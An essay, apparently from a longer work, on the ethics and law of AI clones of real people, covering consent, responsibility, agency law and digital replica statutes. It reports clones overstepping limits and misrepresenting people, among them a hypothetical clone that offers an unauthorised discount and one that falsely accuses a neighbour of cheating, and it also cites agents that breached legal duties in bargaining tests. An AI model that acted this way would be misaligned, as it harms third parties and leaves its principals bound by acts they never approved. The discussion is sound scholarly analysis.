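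The more useful part of the argument is Karpus and Strasser's suggestion that a clone's belief preserves something of the person only if it comes from that person, directly or indirectly. Moe's clone favoured a ban on second homes, and Moe might have agreed after thinking about it. But if the opinion came from the base model's training text, it preserves nothing of Moe, however closely it matches what Moe would think. A clone can therefore become more accurate by guessing better, without preserving more of the person.

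### Freezing a clone of the dead or letting it develop

When the original person dies, the operator can keep the clone unchanged, let it continue changing or delete it. Dennett's agreement with the researchers required deletion.

The case for letting a clone develop is that a living person would have changed. A clone frozen in 2026 will still express its owner's opinions of that year in 2046, and his grandchildren may find it stranger and more stubborn than he would have been. If the best clone is one that changes as its original would have, freezing makes it a little less faithful every year.

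Because the dead supply no new data, changes to the clone would most likely come from newer base models and the people who talk to it. Suppose Moe's emails and interview come to 66,500 words, and the clone writes 1,000 words a week to his family and saves them to its memory. After about 15 months, half the words in the archive will be the clone's own. The family's preferences will also shape it. Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from a dead friend's messages and then founded the company behind Replika, an app whose early versions learned from each conversation to become more like the user. A clone of a dead father that learned this way would gradually become more like the daughter who talks to it.

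Nobody could check whether a clone in 2046 had developed as Moe would have, because he won't be alive to compare it with. Records from his life do allow a partial test. A developer could build a clone from everything Moe wrote before the age of 70, give it the news of the next five years, and compare its answers with what he wrote at 75. If it can't predict how his views changed in that time, it shouldn't be trusted to predict how they would have changed after his death.

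Until clones pass such tests, freezing their recorded values and opinions seems the better default, especially when their words might influence a court or an inheritance dispute. The operator can still tell a clone about events, such as the birth of a great-grandchild. Relatives would probably notice a change in values most. *Identity from the Outside* cites a study of 248 caregivers of people with neurodegenerative disease, in which losing moral traits made a patient seem like a different person more than losing memory did.

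Freezing a clone takes some effort, because the operator has to keep the old base model running or test any new one against saved answers. It also leaves the family with a clone of the father that never learns anything from them. Some will find that sad, but a clone that seems to grow with them may be harder to stop believing in. *Identity from the Outside* warns that this is "not obviously in the mourner's interest", and that the choice shouldn't be made for the bereaved through default settings.

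## Whose act it is, and when using a clone is permissible

Living people, unlike the dead, can apologise for what their clones say, so we can ask whether they should. Suppose Henrik Moe is still in good health, chairs the island's boat club and lets his clone answer members' letters. A member asks about a planned fuel dock, and the clone replies in Moe's name that Aksel Lund, who proposed the dock, cheated his last business partner. The accusation is false, and Moe has never believed it.

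Philosophers who write about clones offer three ways to understand this accusation. It could be Moe's own act, carried out with an unusual tool, the act of a representative who served him badly, or the output of a separate system that its makers and operators must answer for.

### The clone as an extension of the person

When someone fills in a tax return with a calculator, we treat the figures as theirs. What Moe's clone writes can be seen the same way, since he supplied the emails, switched the clone on and gave it the club's letters. Karpus and Strasser add that a person's own beliefs and desires help determine what a good replica says, which isn't true of a calculator. They argue that if this makes the replica an extension of the person, he has grounds to claim at least part ownership of what it produces and must also accept responsibility for the effects.

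Academics who write with clones of themselves have a practical interest in this view. The bioethicists Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu made models that write academic prose in their own styles, and anyone who uses such a model presumably hopes to put their name on the result. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024), which Earp and Porsdam Mann co-wrote, considers whether a clone could give people a kind of "person extension" without prolonging their biological lives.

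The view has trouble with a clone's errors. The accusation against Lund came from the base model, so by Karpus and Strasser's test it preserves nothing of Moe. The less a statement has to do with Moe, the weaker the case for calling it his, so he could most easily disown whatever his clone made up. A defender could reply that Moe is responsible because he used the tool, however little it resembled him. That is sensible, but he would be responsible for any other unreliable machine in the same way.

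Karpus and Strasser observe that if a clone closely matches a person's psychology, people might be inclined to hold her partly responsible for it, even if she never consented to it. On that reasoning, the more closely Vanniall's double resembled her, the more she would have to answer for what it agreed to. Karpus and Strasser call this result "rather repugnant" and suggest that a causal link between a person and an event may not be enough to make the person responsible.

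### The clone as a representative

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, treats an avatar that acts for someone as that person's proxy. She borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between standing for something, which means representing it, and standing in for it, which means taking its place. The word "cup" stands for a cup, but nobody can drink from it, while oat milk can stand in for cow's milk without representing it. A full proxy both stands for a person and stands in for them, and on this view only a full proxy's acts count as the person's own.

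On this view, fidelity matters because a proxy's job is to make the choice the person would have made. The view also limits which of the proxy's acts count as the person's. In Sweeney's example, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, where John picks a fight. The vote counts as Bill's act, but the fight doesn't. The philosopher Garcia-Godinez, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, traces such limits to the power that the person grants the proxy. If Moe authorised his clone only to explain the club's rules, the accusation against Lund was as far outside its job as the fight was outside John's. If Moe told it to give members his frank opinion of the dock, he has a weaker case for disowning the accusation.

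Sweeney worries most about what she calls the epistemic gap: a proxy must often decide without knowing what the person would want, for instance when Bill's preferred candidate turns out to be a fraud just before the vote. A human proxy might ask Bill's friends or consider his other opinions, though even humans have no settled rules for this. A clone would guess, and Bill would be responsible for an act he might never have chosen. Sweeney argues that telling the clone to do nothing when it is unsure wouldn't help much, because such gaps are everywhere and failing to act can also do harm.

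A person may not notice when this responsibility begins. Sweeney thinks that a clone could gradually become a full proxy, and that whether it is one depends partly on how other people treat it. If Jeremy Allaire's employees come to treat his clone's answers as his decisions, the clone will have become his representative even if he never formally appointed it.

The comparison with human representatives is imperfect because a clone never agreed to the job. Sweeney says that people set up proxy relations by mutual consent, and a human who accepts the job can be blamed for doing it badly. Calling a clone unfaithful describes a mismatch between its acts and Moe's wishes, but doesn't identify anyone who did wrong.

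Danaher and Nyholm are also close to this view. According to *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), they hold that clones can't copy anyone's conscious perspective, so they can only be proxies or agents working on someone's behalf.

### The clone as a separate system

The first argument for treating a clone as a separate system concerns who controls it. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) points out that even unpredictable output depends on many choices by developers, who select the training data, set the clone's goals and decide what to filter. The institutions that design and deploy a clone therefore have some responsibility for what it says. This is the most natural view when the original person had no part in making the clone, as with Vanniall's double.

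It also fits how Schwitzgebel's team handled DigiDan. They could publish its text only with Dennett's consent, and until he approved a passage, it was just a result of their experiment.

The danger is that people could disown their clones whenever it suited them. An executive who refers employees to his clone wants them to act on its answers as if they were his own, so he can't reasonably call it someone else's software when an answer does harm. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, asks whether Caryn Marjorie is responsible for what CarynAI said and for how people used it. She probably bears some responsibility, because she agreed to the clone, promoted it and shared in the income, but the company probably shares that responsibility because it controlled the clone's instructions.

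Each view seems right about some uses. If Moe reads a draft, corrects it and sends it, the letter is his, even if the clone wrote it. When he lets the clone answer letters he hasn't read, it represents him, and he is responsible for how it does the job he gave it. If strangers build a clone from his emails, they are responsible for it. Moe owes Lund a correction and an apology because he put the clone in a position to accuse Lund, though he didn't make the accusation himself. The company that built the clone may owe Lund something too, particularly if it knew that its clones invent facts about people.

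### Blame without credit

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems properly answerable for it. The system can't bear responsibility itself, and its makers and users can each say they didn't choose what it did, because they didn't directly control it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they matter.

Clones seem to make the gap easier to fill, because each one imitates a particular person whom others can blame. Danaher and Nyholm warn that this works only if that person was responsible for making and using the clone. Sweeney sees a risk that people will fill the gap too readily. An employer could make clones of its staff so that a named employee takes the blame when an automated decision goes wrong.

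Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and others have argued that people who use generative AI face a credit-blame asymmetry. Carelessness is enough to make them blameworthy for a harmful result, but they deserve praise for a good one only if they contributed skill or effort. If Moe's clone writes a fine speech for the club's anniversary, members may admire the software, but they will blame Moe if the clone slanders Lund.

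This asymmetry between blame and credit needn't be unfair. Someone who lets a dog off the lead is at fault if it bites a child, but deserves no praise if it doesn't. Still, the asymmetry makes it harder to build a reputation on a clone's work. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think it can affect designers too. When a clone works well, it seems to act independently, which hides the designers' contribution, and designers who get no recognition may start to take less care.

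Personalising a model appears to reduce the asymmetry between credit and blame. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced helpful or harmful text with AI. Participants generally gave the person more credit if the model was trained on that person's earlier work. Personalisation made little difference to blame, except to some extent in China. In *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, 774 people in the UK saw identical paintings, described as made by hand, with a standard image generator or with one personalised to the artist. They gave the artist more credit when the generator was personalised, and saw the artist as having a stronger claim to authorship and commercial rights.

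Both studies measured how people assign credit, which may differ from the credit anyone deserves. They also concerned users who set out to make something, whereas Allaire isn't involved when an employee consults his clone. People may therefore give less credit to him for a good answer than to an artist who made a picture with a personalised tool.

### Five conditions for using a clone

Whoever is responsible for a clone, it is a separate question whether anyone should make it. Danaher and Nyholm offer what they call a minimally viable permissibility principle, which they hope people with very different moral views can accept. It states that making and using a clone is permissible if it meets five conditions:

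1. The original person gives informed consent to the clone's creation and to its continued use.
2. The clone does at least some good.
3. Other people who deal with the clone know that it is a clone.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks of harm.
5. Nothing suggests that the situation calls for the real person to be present.

The second condition is easy to meet, because the clone only has to do some good that others could recognise. A clone that amuses its owner would qualify, but one that only enriches an identity thief would not. The third condition protects people from trusting a clone as they would trust the person. Danaher and Nyholm's example is a patient who hears from a doctor's clone that he has cancer and should put his affairs in order. They would extend the condition to people's clones of themselves if, for instance, the owner has dementia and might confuse the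 two.

The fifth condition concerns occasions when a substitute defeats the purpose. Someone who sends a clone to chat with his wife after work gives her a conversation without his attention. Voinea and colleagues argue that some of the value of a close relationship depends on both people experiencing it. If a clone keeps up a friendship, its owner may not know what it said. They accept that a clone could do some good, for example by talking to a lonely grandparent abroad between video calls and sending the grandchild a summary. Customs may also change. Danaher and Nyholm note that paying strangers to mourn at a funeral seems disrespectful in some cultures and respectful in others.

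Using a clone is permissible if it meets all five conditions, but a clone that fails one may still be permissible for some other reason. Using a clone can also be permissible without being a good idea. Danaher and Nyholm judge that DigiDan met all five conditions, and they treat whether it was a good idea as a separate question, which they answer with "probably". One permissible clone is enough for their argument against Dennett's proposed ban, since it would show that a ban on all clones goes too far.

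A clone that fails some of the principle's conditions may still be permissible. To show that it is wrong, one has to explain what is wrong with it, such as the harm it does or the right it violates. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* nonetheless describes the principle as almost a "baseline checklist", and Danaher and Nyholm themselves suggest that a clone becomes less permissible as it fails more of the conditions, which doesn't follow from the principle alone.

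### Consenting to what nobody can foresee

Danaher and Nyholm set a high standard for consent. People must know who is copying them and why. They may try the clone and veto it before its release, and they can withdraw consent at any time. The operator must ask again before changing the clone's form or use, which presumably includes moving it to a new base model.

Even with all this, people don't know what their clone will say. Because a clone can answer questions the person never answered, Kozlovski and Makhortykh find it unclear whether informed consent is possible even in principle. They raise the possibility that nobody can truly consent to being cloned, just as nobody can truly consent to being a slave.

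Trying the clone first helps less than one might expect. Suppose Moe asks his clone 200 varied questions and finds nothing objectionable. If in fact 1.5% of its answers are objectionable, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one clone in twenty with this defect would therefore pass the test. A clone that passed and then gave 100 answers a day would say something objectionable three times every two days. Moe also can't test for kinds of question he doesn't think of. Sarah Baldeo probably wouldn't have thought to ask her clone how to get round her.

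Still, people often consent to things they can't foresee in detail. A patient agrees to an operation without knowing how it will turn out, and a woman who lets her brother manage her money can't list his future decisions. Informed consent normally requires understanding what might go wrong and roughly how often. By that standard, Moe could agree to a clone that sometimes invents facts about his neighbours, provided someone had warned him. But nobody may be able to tell him how often it will happen, since the large tests of fidelity used surveys, not letters about fuel docks. The woman's brother also knows without being told that he shouldn't accuse her neighbours of fraud, whereas a clone might do so.

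Bioethics Today's *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* raises a deeper objection, that living with clones may change the standards by which people judge them, in ways nobody can know in advance. Someone might approve today of a clone that will comfort her children, and be horrified by it in five years. But having a child or emigrating can change people's standards too, and adults can still consent to those. The objection better supports letting people withdraw than denying that they can consent at all.

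Garcia-Godinez distinguishes consent, which gives permission, from authorisation, which gives a proxy the power to act for someone. Dennett permitted DigiDan to exist but didn't give it the power to state his views. He had to accept the risk that it would produce bad philosophy, without having to accept what it said as his own. Most adults could give informed consent to a clone on those terms. Authorising a clone to speak for them on every subject is much harder to justify, because nobody can describe the range of statements they would be accepting. That range is easier to grasp when the clone has a narrow job, such as explaining the boat club's rules.

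Kozlovski asks whether Marjorie could withdraw her clone from the market after users had become attached to it. Under Danaher and Nyholm's principle she could, though users' attachment might be a good reason to give them notice. Enforcing the decision is harder, as Marjorie found when Forever Voices kept its version running.

Danaher and Nyholm recommend that anyone who wants to clone a person after death get that person's consent while they are alive. Without consent, they suggest a waiting period modelled on copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death. Anyone could then make the clone, possibly with earlier exceptions for research on public figures. Even after the wait, they think a decent person would avoid making a clone of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny. Kozlovski mentions a proposal to let people put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills.

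### Whether anyone can contain the risks

Danaher and Nyholm expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet. They compare a digital clone with an imaginary biological copy of a person, which could be in only one place at a time and which others could lock up if it caused trouble. A digital clone is easy to copy and hard to destroy, so its owner may lose control of it much as record companies lost control of music files. They say they aren't qualified to judge whether security measures or "kill switches" could make the risk acceptable. Danaher sums up their view on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), by calling the risks significant and hard to mitigate appropriately.

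They also offer only a rough answer to who should reduce the risks. By default, it should be whoever has the most control over the clone's effects, which may be the user or the software company. Sometimes it should instead be whoever benefits most or can best afford it, such as an employer that asks its staff to use clones.

Because of these doubts, the principle doesn't settle whether most of the clones people actually use are permissible. DigiDan, a small experiment, is permissible under the principle. It met the fourth condition because few people had access to it and the researchers had agreed to delete it. A commercial clone with thousands of users has neither safeguard. If such clones usually fail the condition, the principle doesn't establish that they are permissible. It doesn't establish that they are wrong either, because a clone can be permissible without meeting the conditions.

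Much of the disagreement is also about what counts as "appropriate." Two people could accept the principle and still disagree about Allaire's clone, because one thinks an occasional wrong answer is a tolerable risk in an office and the other doesn't.

### Weighing harm and benefit case by case

Hurshman and colleagues tackle that disagreement more directly in a paper published in July 2026. The paper grew out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025, according to an earlier version (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025, in *Beyond Deepfakes*). Its 23 authors include Nyholm, Sweeney, Schwitzgebel, Porsdam Mann, Earp and Kozlovski, so people who had described clones quite differently agreed on a common framework.

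One proposed framework treats a clone as a tool for a particular context, not as a general-purpose technology. The main considerations are harm and proportionality, meaning whether the benefits of a use justify its risks. A second tier has four supporting values: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value matters can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

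Suppose a widow makes a private clone of her husband, who never mentioned cloning before he died. Because he didn't consent, Danaher and Nyholm's principle can't show that the clone is permissible. Under the two-tier framework, the missing permission would count against the clone, but limited access and a low risk of harm would count in its favour. If the widow then sold access to strangers, the balance would change even though the software was the same.

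This flexibility is useful, but when consent is one consideration among several, a large enough benefit to other people might outweigh someone's objection to being cloned. A clone of a living person who has refused never meets the conditions of Danaher and Nyholm's principle. A framework based on weighing would need another rule to protect that person, especially when the people doing the weighing also profit from the clone.

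Social scientists already face this problem when they clone people in large numbers. In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) criticises such research from a feminist perspective. Her main example is a study in which researchers downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users, rebuilt their network with clones and tested how changes to the platform's algorithms affected the spread of misinformation. An ethics board decided that the study didn't need the users' explicit consent because their posts were public.

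Brooke objects that publishing a post is different from agreeing to a replica that will simulate new behaviour. She draws on feminist theories of relational agency, which hold that what people do depends on their relationships and on who has power over them. A woman may express a political opinion in a private group but keep quiet about it in a public thread, or leave a discussion because others are hostile to women. A clone built from her public posts has no record of why she stayed silent, and may treat all her interactions as though they happened in the same setting. It may also persist after she deletes the posts.

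Brooke proposes that researchers use donated data and give donors a dashboard that shows each use and lets them withdraw from future studies. This would put Danaher and Nyholm's ongoing consent into practice, though she doesn't test the proposal. People who spread misinformation may be less willing to donate their data, which would leave gaps in the network researchers want to study. The two-tier framework might permit such a study without consent if the researchers published only overall patterns and then deleted the clones. Brooke would still object, because she thinks the replica itself takes something from people, even if no one sees it.

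### Clones of Holocaust survivors

Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply the five conditions to generative clones of Holocaust survivors, where both the benefits and the risks are unusually serious. Museums already have interactive recordings of survivors. In the Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony* project, visitors ask a question and software plays the closest matching answer from filmed interviews. Every word comes from the survivor, so this isn't a clone. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a generative version that could rephrase the testimony and answer new questions, using a synthetic version of the survivor's face and voice.

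The main example is Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz. In 1995 she returned there and declared, "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis." Many survivors disagreed with her. She recorded her interview for the project in 2016 and died in 2019. If no recorded answer matches a visitor's question, the system plays a clip in which Kor asks them to rephrase it or says she has no comment.

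A clone could misrepresent Kor by making her sound like most survivors and playing down her forgiveness, because language models tend towards common views. If the developers corrected for this too strongly, the clone might instead forgive everybody and turn her into a caricature. Visitors could also ask what she thinks of the Rwandan genocide or the war in Ukraine. Kor forgave the Nazis in her own name, and nobody can infer from that whether she would have forgiven other killers.

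Kozlovski and Makhortykh think such a clone could meet three of the conditions. The real person will soon be unable to appear, because the last survivors are dying. The clone would have some educational value, although for genocide testimony they prefer the stricter test of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Museum visitors would know they were talking to a clone, but they would also need to know which answers came from the testimony and which the model had made up.

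Consent is a harder question. Many living survivors are very old and may not fully understand the technology, and their wish to preserve their stories may lead them to agree too quickly. It is unclear whether relatives or the archive that holds the testimony could consent for survivors who have died. Kor consented to an interview in which she gave every answer herself, but that doesn't amount to consent to a clone that adds answers of its own.

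To reduce the risks, Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest filters, regular audits and trained guides who discuss the conversation with visitors afterwards, though they admit that most such measures would make the experience less immersive. A clone of Heinrich Himmler expressed regret and said that his actions "went much further than I intended", which wrongly suggests that he was not committed to the genocide he organised. A clone of Anne Frank for schools avoided blaming the Nazis for her death and moved on to the lessons of history. A curator who deploys such a clone may have to answer for statements she didn't write or expect.

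Their most practical idea is to let the clone say "I" freely only when it quotes the survivor, and have it introduce anything else with a disclaimer. For example, Kor's clone could say that she never worked in the gas chambers, then report what another survivor said about them. That would be much better than inventing an answer without saying so, but visitors would still hear the added sentences in Kor's voice. The Arizona judges had a similar objection to the Pelkey video.

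Kozlovski and Makhortykh don't reach a final verdict, and they encourage museums to experiment. The recorded version seems hard to beat. A clone's main advantage is that it can answer questions Kor never answered, but she didn't consent to those answers and nobody can check them. A museum could use AI to find the right clip more often, and leave her "no comment" as it is.

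## When a clone's words and acts bind the person, and who is liable

If Aksel Lund lost the contract for the fuel dock because of the false accusation, he could sue Henrik Moe, and a court would have to decide who is liable even though philosophers disagree about whose act it was. Most legal disputes over clones will probably be more ordinary cases in which a clone makes a promise, someone relies on it, and the person it imitates doesn't want to keep it. Lawyers already have rules for promises that one person makes on behalf of another, but they developed them for human representatives.

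### How one person can bind another

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard American summary of the rules. Courts often rely on it, though it isn't legislation. An agent's promise can bind the principal through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

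An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act as he does. The principal needn't have mentioned the particular act. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who hands her assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks up the phone before he can ask how to send it. He chooses FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. He probably has authority to do so, and she would have to reimburse him.

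Apparent authority, by contrast, exists if the outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal did. The law professor Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's chief drafter, illustrates its limits with a case (DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*). A man with a Recovery Express email address agreed to buy scrap railcars from CSX Transportation, and his cheque for about $115,757 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The address showed that he had some connection with the company, but not that he could commit it to such a purchase. The court remarked that otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president. The man's own claims to represent the company didn't count, because apparent authority has to come from the principal.

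Ratification is a principal's approval of another's act after the fact. It gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start (American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*). A principal can ratify an act without saying so. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), for example, someone who knows of an unauthorised deal and accepts its benefit has ratified it.

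### Why a clone is not legally an agent

These rules don't apply directly to clones, because only a legal person can be an agent, and a computer program isn't one. DeMott explains that agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions unexpectedly, the user faces the same consequences as with any other machine. DeMott says a malfunctioning program is not comparable to an employee who goes off on business of his own, for whose acts the employer can sometimes escape liability.

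Desai and Riedl add that the rules for human agents wouldn't work well on software anyway. A human agent agrees to serve and has reason to fear a lawsuit if he oversteps, but neither is true of a program. They suggest using agency law as a list of harms to prevent and building the safeguards into the technology. For example, a shop's website can reject an agent's order, and developers could train agents to avoid conflicts of interest. But in Liu's bargaining tests, which were based on an agent's legal duties, even the model with the lowest breach rate breached at least one duty in 18% of its agreements.

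The main American statute on the subject, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), also treats programs as tools. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The official comments define the act's term "electronic agent" as a machine with "no independent volition of its own". Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A message is attributable to a person if it resulted from that person's act, which includes setting up a program that sends it.

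The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. A clone that composes its own offers is arguably the kind of AI they foresaw, so someone could still argue that the old rule doesn't fit it.

A clone's owner can be worse off if the law treats the clone as a tool rather than an agent. A principal can sometimes disown what a human agent did beyond his authority, but the owner of a tool can't use that defence, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The owner has to rely on other defences, mainly the law of mistake, which under the act governs most of the program's own errors.

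The act covers only business, consumer and government transactions, so it mostly doesn't apply to Jack Luo's dating profile. It might still bind him to any terms of use that his agent accepted when it joined the site.

### What courts and legislators have decided so far

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot that did not imitate a real person. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, if they did so within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused.

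Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

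The decision rests on negligent misrepresentation, not agency. Moffatt won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. The same reasoning would suit an executive who refers people to a clone. But an owner who had tested the clone carefully could argue that he wasn't negligent, a defence he wouldn't have if owners had to keep every promise their clones made. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

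California law now rules out Air Canada's argument. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to PYMNTS (2026), bars people who build, adapt or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by blaming the system for the harm. The law doesn't settle which of them has to pay. If Sarah Baldeo's clone gave a stranger disastrous advice, she and the company that made it could still blame each other.

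Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool "however advanced" it is. The court found that the user had gained access, because the requests to Amazon came from the user's browser and not from Perplexity's servers.

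The ruling is preliminary and concerns hacking, not contracts. It also depends on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents increasingly run on their developers' servers, and that the judges left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. He proposes that an agent carrying out its user's request would share the user's permission, unless the developer used the visit for its own purposes. This seems a better test than the location of a server, which users rarely know. But Amazon sees only the agent's requests, not the user's instructions, so it might need a lawsuit to find out whose purposes the agent served.

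### A discount the chief executive didn't approve

Suppose Dana Reyes runs an Oregon company that makes industrial freezers. Her clone answers routine business email from her account and in her name. Keller Metals, which supplies the company with steel, wants to buy a freezer with a list price of $50,000. The clone offers it for $40,000, and Keller accepts. Reyes is furious when she finds out.

If she told the clone it could give good suppliers up to 20% off, she has no case, because she approved the discount in advance. The company must sell at $40,000.

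The result is less certain if Reyes had told the clone only to keep suppliers happy. With a human assistant, a court would ask whether he reasonably believed that this instruction covered a $10,000 discount. He might have, if Reyes often gave discounts of that size. It is doubtful that a clone believes anything, so a court could instead ask what a sensible assistant with the same instructions would have believed, or it could skip the question of belief and treat the email as Reyes's own.

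Suppose she had limited the clone to discounts of 10%, but had told Keller that it handled her pricing. The clone had no actual authority to offer 20%, but Keller couldn't have known that. DeMott describes an old case about Thomas Edison's record company, whose agent hired singers for recitals. The company had secretly told him to promise fees that depended on the revenue from each recital. He promised ordinary fees instead, and the company had to honour them, because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. Keller could make the same argument if discounts of 20% are common in the trade.

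If Reyes had never mentioned the clone, Keller would have thought she wrote the email herself. Desai and Riedl explain that under agency law, an outsider who doesn't know a principal exists can hold the agent to the contract, since the agent is the only party the outsider knew about. Keller's situation would be the reverse, because Keller would know about Reyes but not the clone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives a simpler answer, which is that the offer is attributable to Reyes because she set up a program to send email in her name. An executive who hides her clone is therefore probably easier to hold to its promises than one who discloses the clone and its limits.

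Such an announcement could protect her. If Reyes had written to Keller that the clone wasn't allowed to agree prices and that she confirmed all discounts personally, Keller couldn't reasonably have taken the clone's email as final. A vague disclaimer at the bottom of each message would protect her less. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy, but the airline was still held liable.

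The size of the discount also matters. The clone's $40,000 offer looks like ordinary business, but if it had offered the freezer for $500, Keller would have had good reason to suspect an error, and the company could probably have cancelled the sale under the law of mistake.

Some owners settle such cases without going to court. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, describes a business whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained the mistake. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who instead honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted.

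What Reyes does next can also change the result. Suppose she had warned Keller about the clone's limits, so the company isn't bound, but Keller has already paid the $40,000. If she knows about the discount and keeps the money, she has probably ratified the sale. She can't accept the payment and then demand the other $10,000, because a principal can't split a transaction and take only the benefits, according to the notes to California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*.

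If her accounts department banked the payment and she knew nothing about the discount, she hasn't ratified anything. DeMott's *Ratification* describes a man whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The man recovered $25,000 from a fund for clients of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had accepted the settlement. The court refused to assume this without examining the facts further, because nothing he signed indicated that taking the money would have that effect.

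DeMott also warns that the power to ratify can be unfair to the outsider. If Reyes could wait a month before deciding, she could approve the sale if the market price fell to $35,000 and disown it if the price rose to $55,000. Meanwhile Keller, believing it had a deal, would have stopped looking for another freezer. A clone that makes dozens of offers a day would give its owner dozens of these chances to wait and see, so courts may have good reason to treat an owner's silence as approval sooner than they would with a human agent.

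Reyes has little chance of recovering her loss. A human agent who exceeded his authority might have to compensate her, but a clone has no money and nobody can sue it. She could try the company that supplied the clone, though software companies' terms of service usually disclaim responsibility for errors. Keller has the same problem whenever Reyes isn't bound, because an outsider can often sue a human agent who falsely claimed authority but can't sue a clone.

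A clone may also keep making promises after its owner dies. Under the Restatement, a human agent's actual authority ends once he has notice of the principal's death, but outsiders who don't know of the death may still be able to rely on the agent. If a self-employed carpenter dies and his clone accepts three more jobs that week, it is unclear what would count as notice to the clone, or whether the customers could claim against his estate.

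### Laws that protect a face and a voice

Agency law covers what a clone promises, while a newer group of laws covers whether anyone may make the clone. Lawmakers wrote these newer laws mainly with actors, musicians and deepfakes in mind, and used the term "digital replica" for what they were regulating.

California's AB 2602, in force since 1 January 2025, covers clauses in contracts for personal or professional services that allow a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that covers them. The law isn't limited to performers, so it could apply to a lecturer whose college wants an avatar to teach her classes. But a description such as "answering students' questions about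 accounting" might well be specific enough, even though it doesn't specify what the avatar will say.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further and give everyone a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People could sue those who make or distribute unauthorised replicas, and online platforms would have to remove the replicas after a complaint. The right would continue for a time after death, and the bill exempts uses such as news and parody. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025 and will have to do so again if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

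*Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) compares the definitions in these laws. New York's covers a simulation of someone's "voice or likeness" that an ordinary person couldn't readily tell from the real thing, and California's and Illinois's also emphasise realism. The NO FAKES Act likewise requires a highly realistic voice or visual likeness. These laws can cover new speech, since a convincing copy of an actor's voice is a replica whatever words it speaks. They don't seem to cover new text that only reads like the person's own. The Pelkey video used a real man's face and voice, so it resembles what lawmakers had in mind, whereas DigiDan produced only text and would fall outside the definitions even if it fooled experts.

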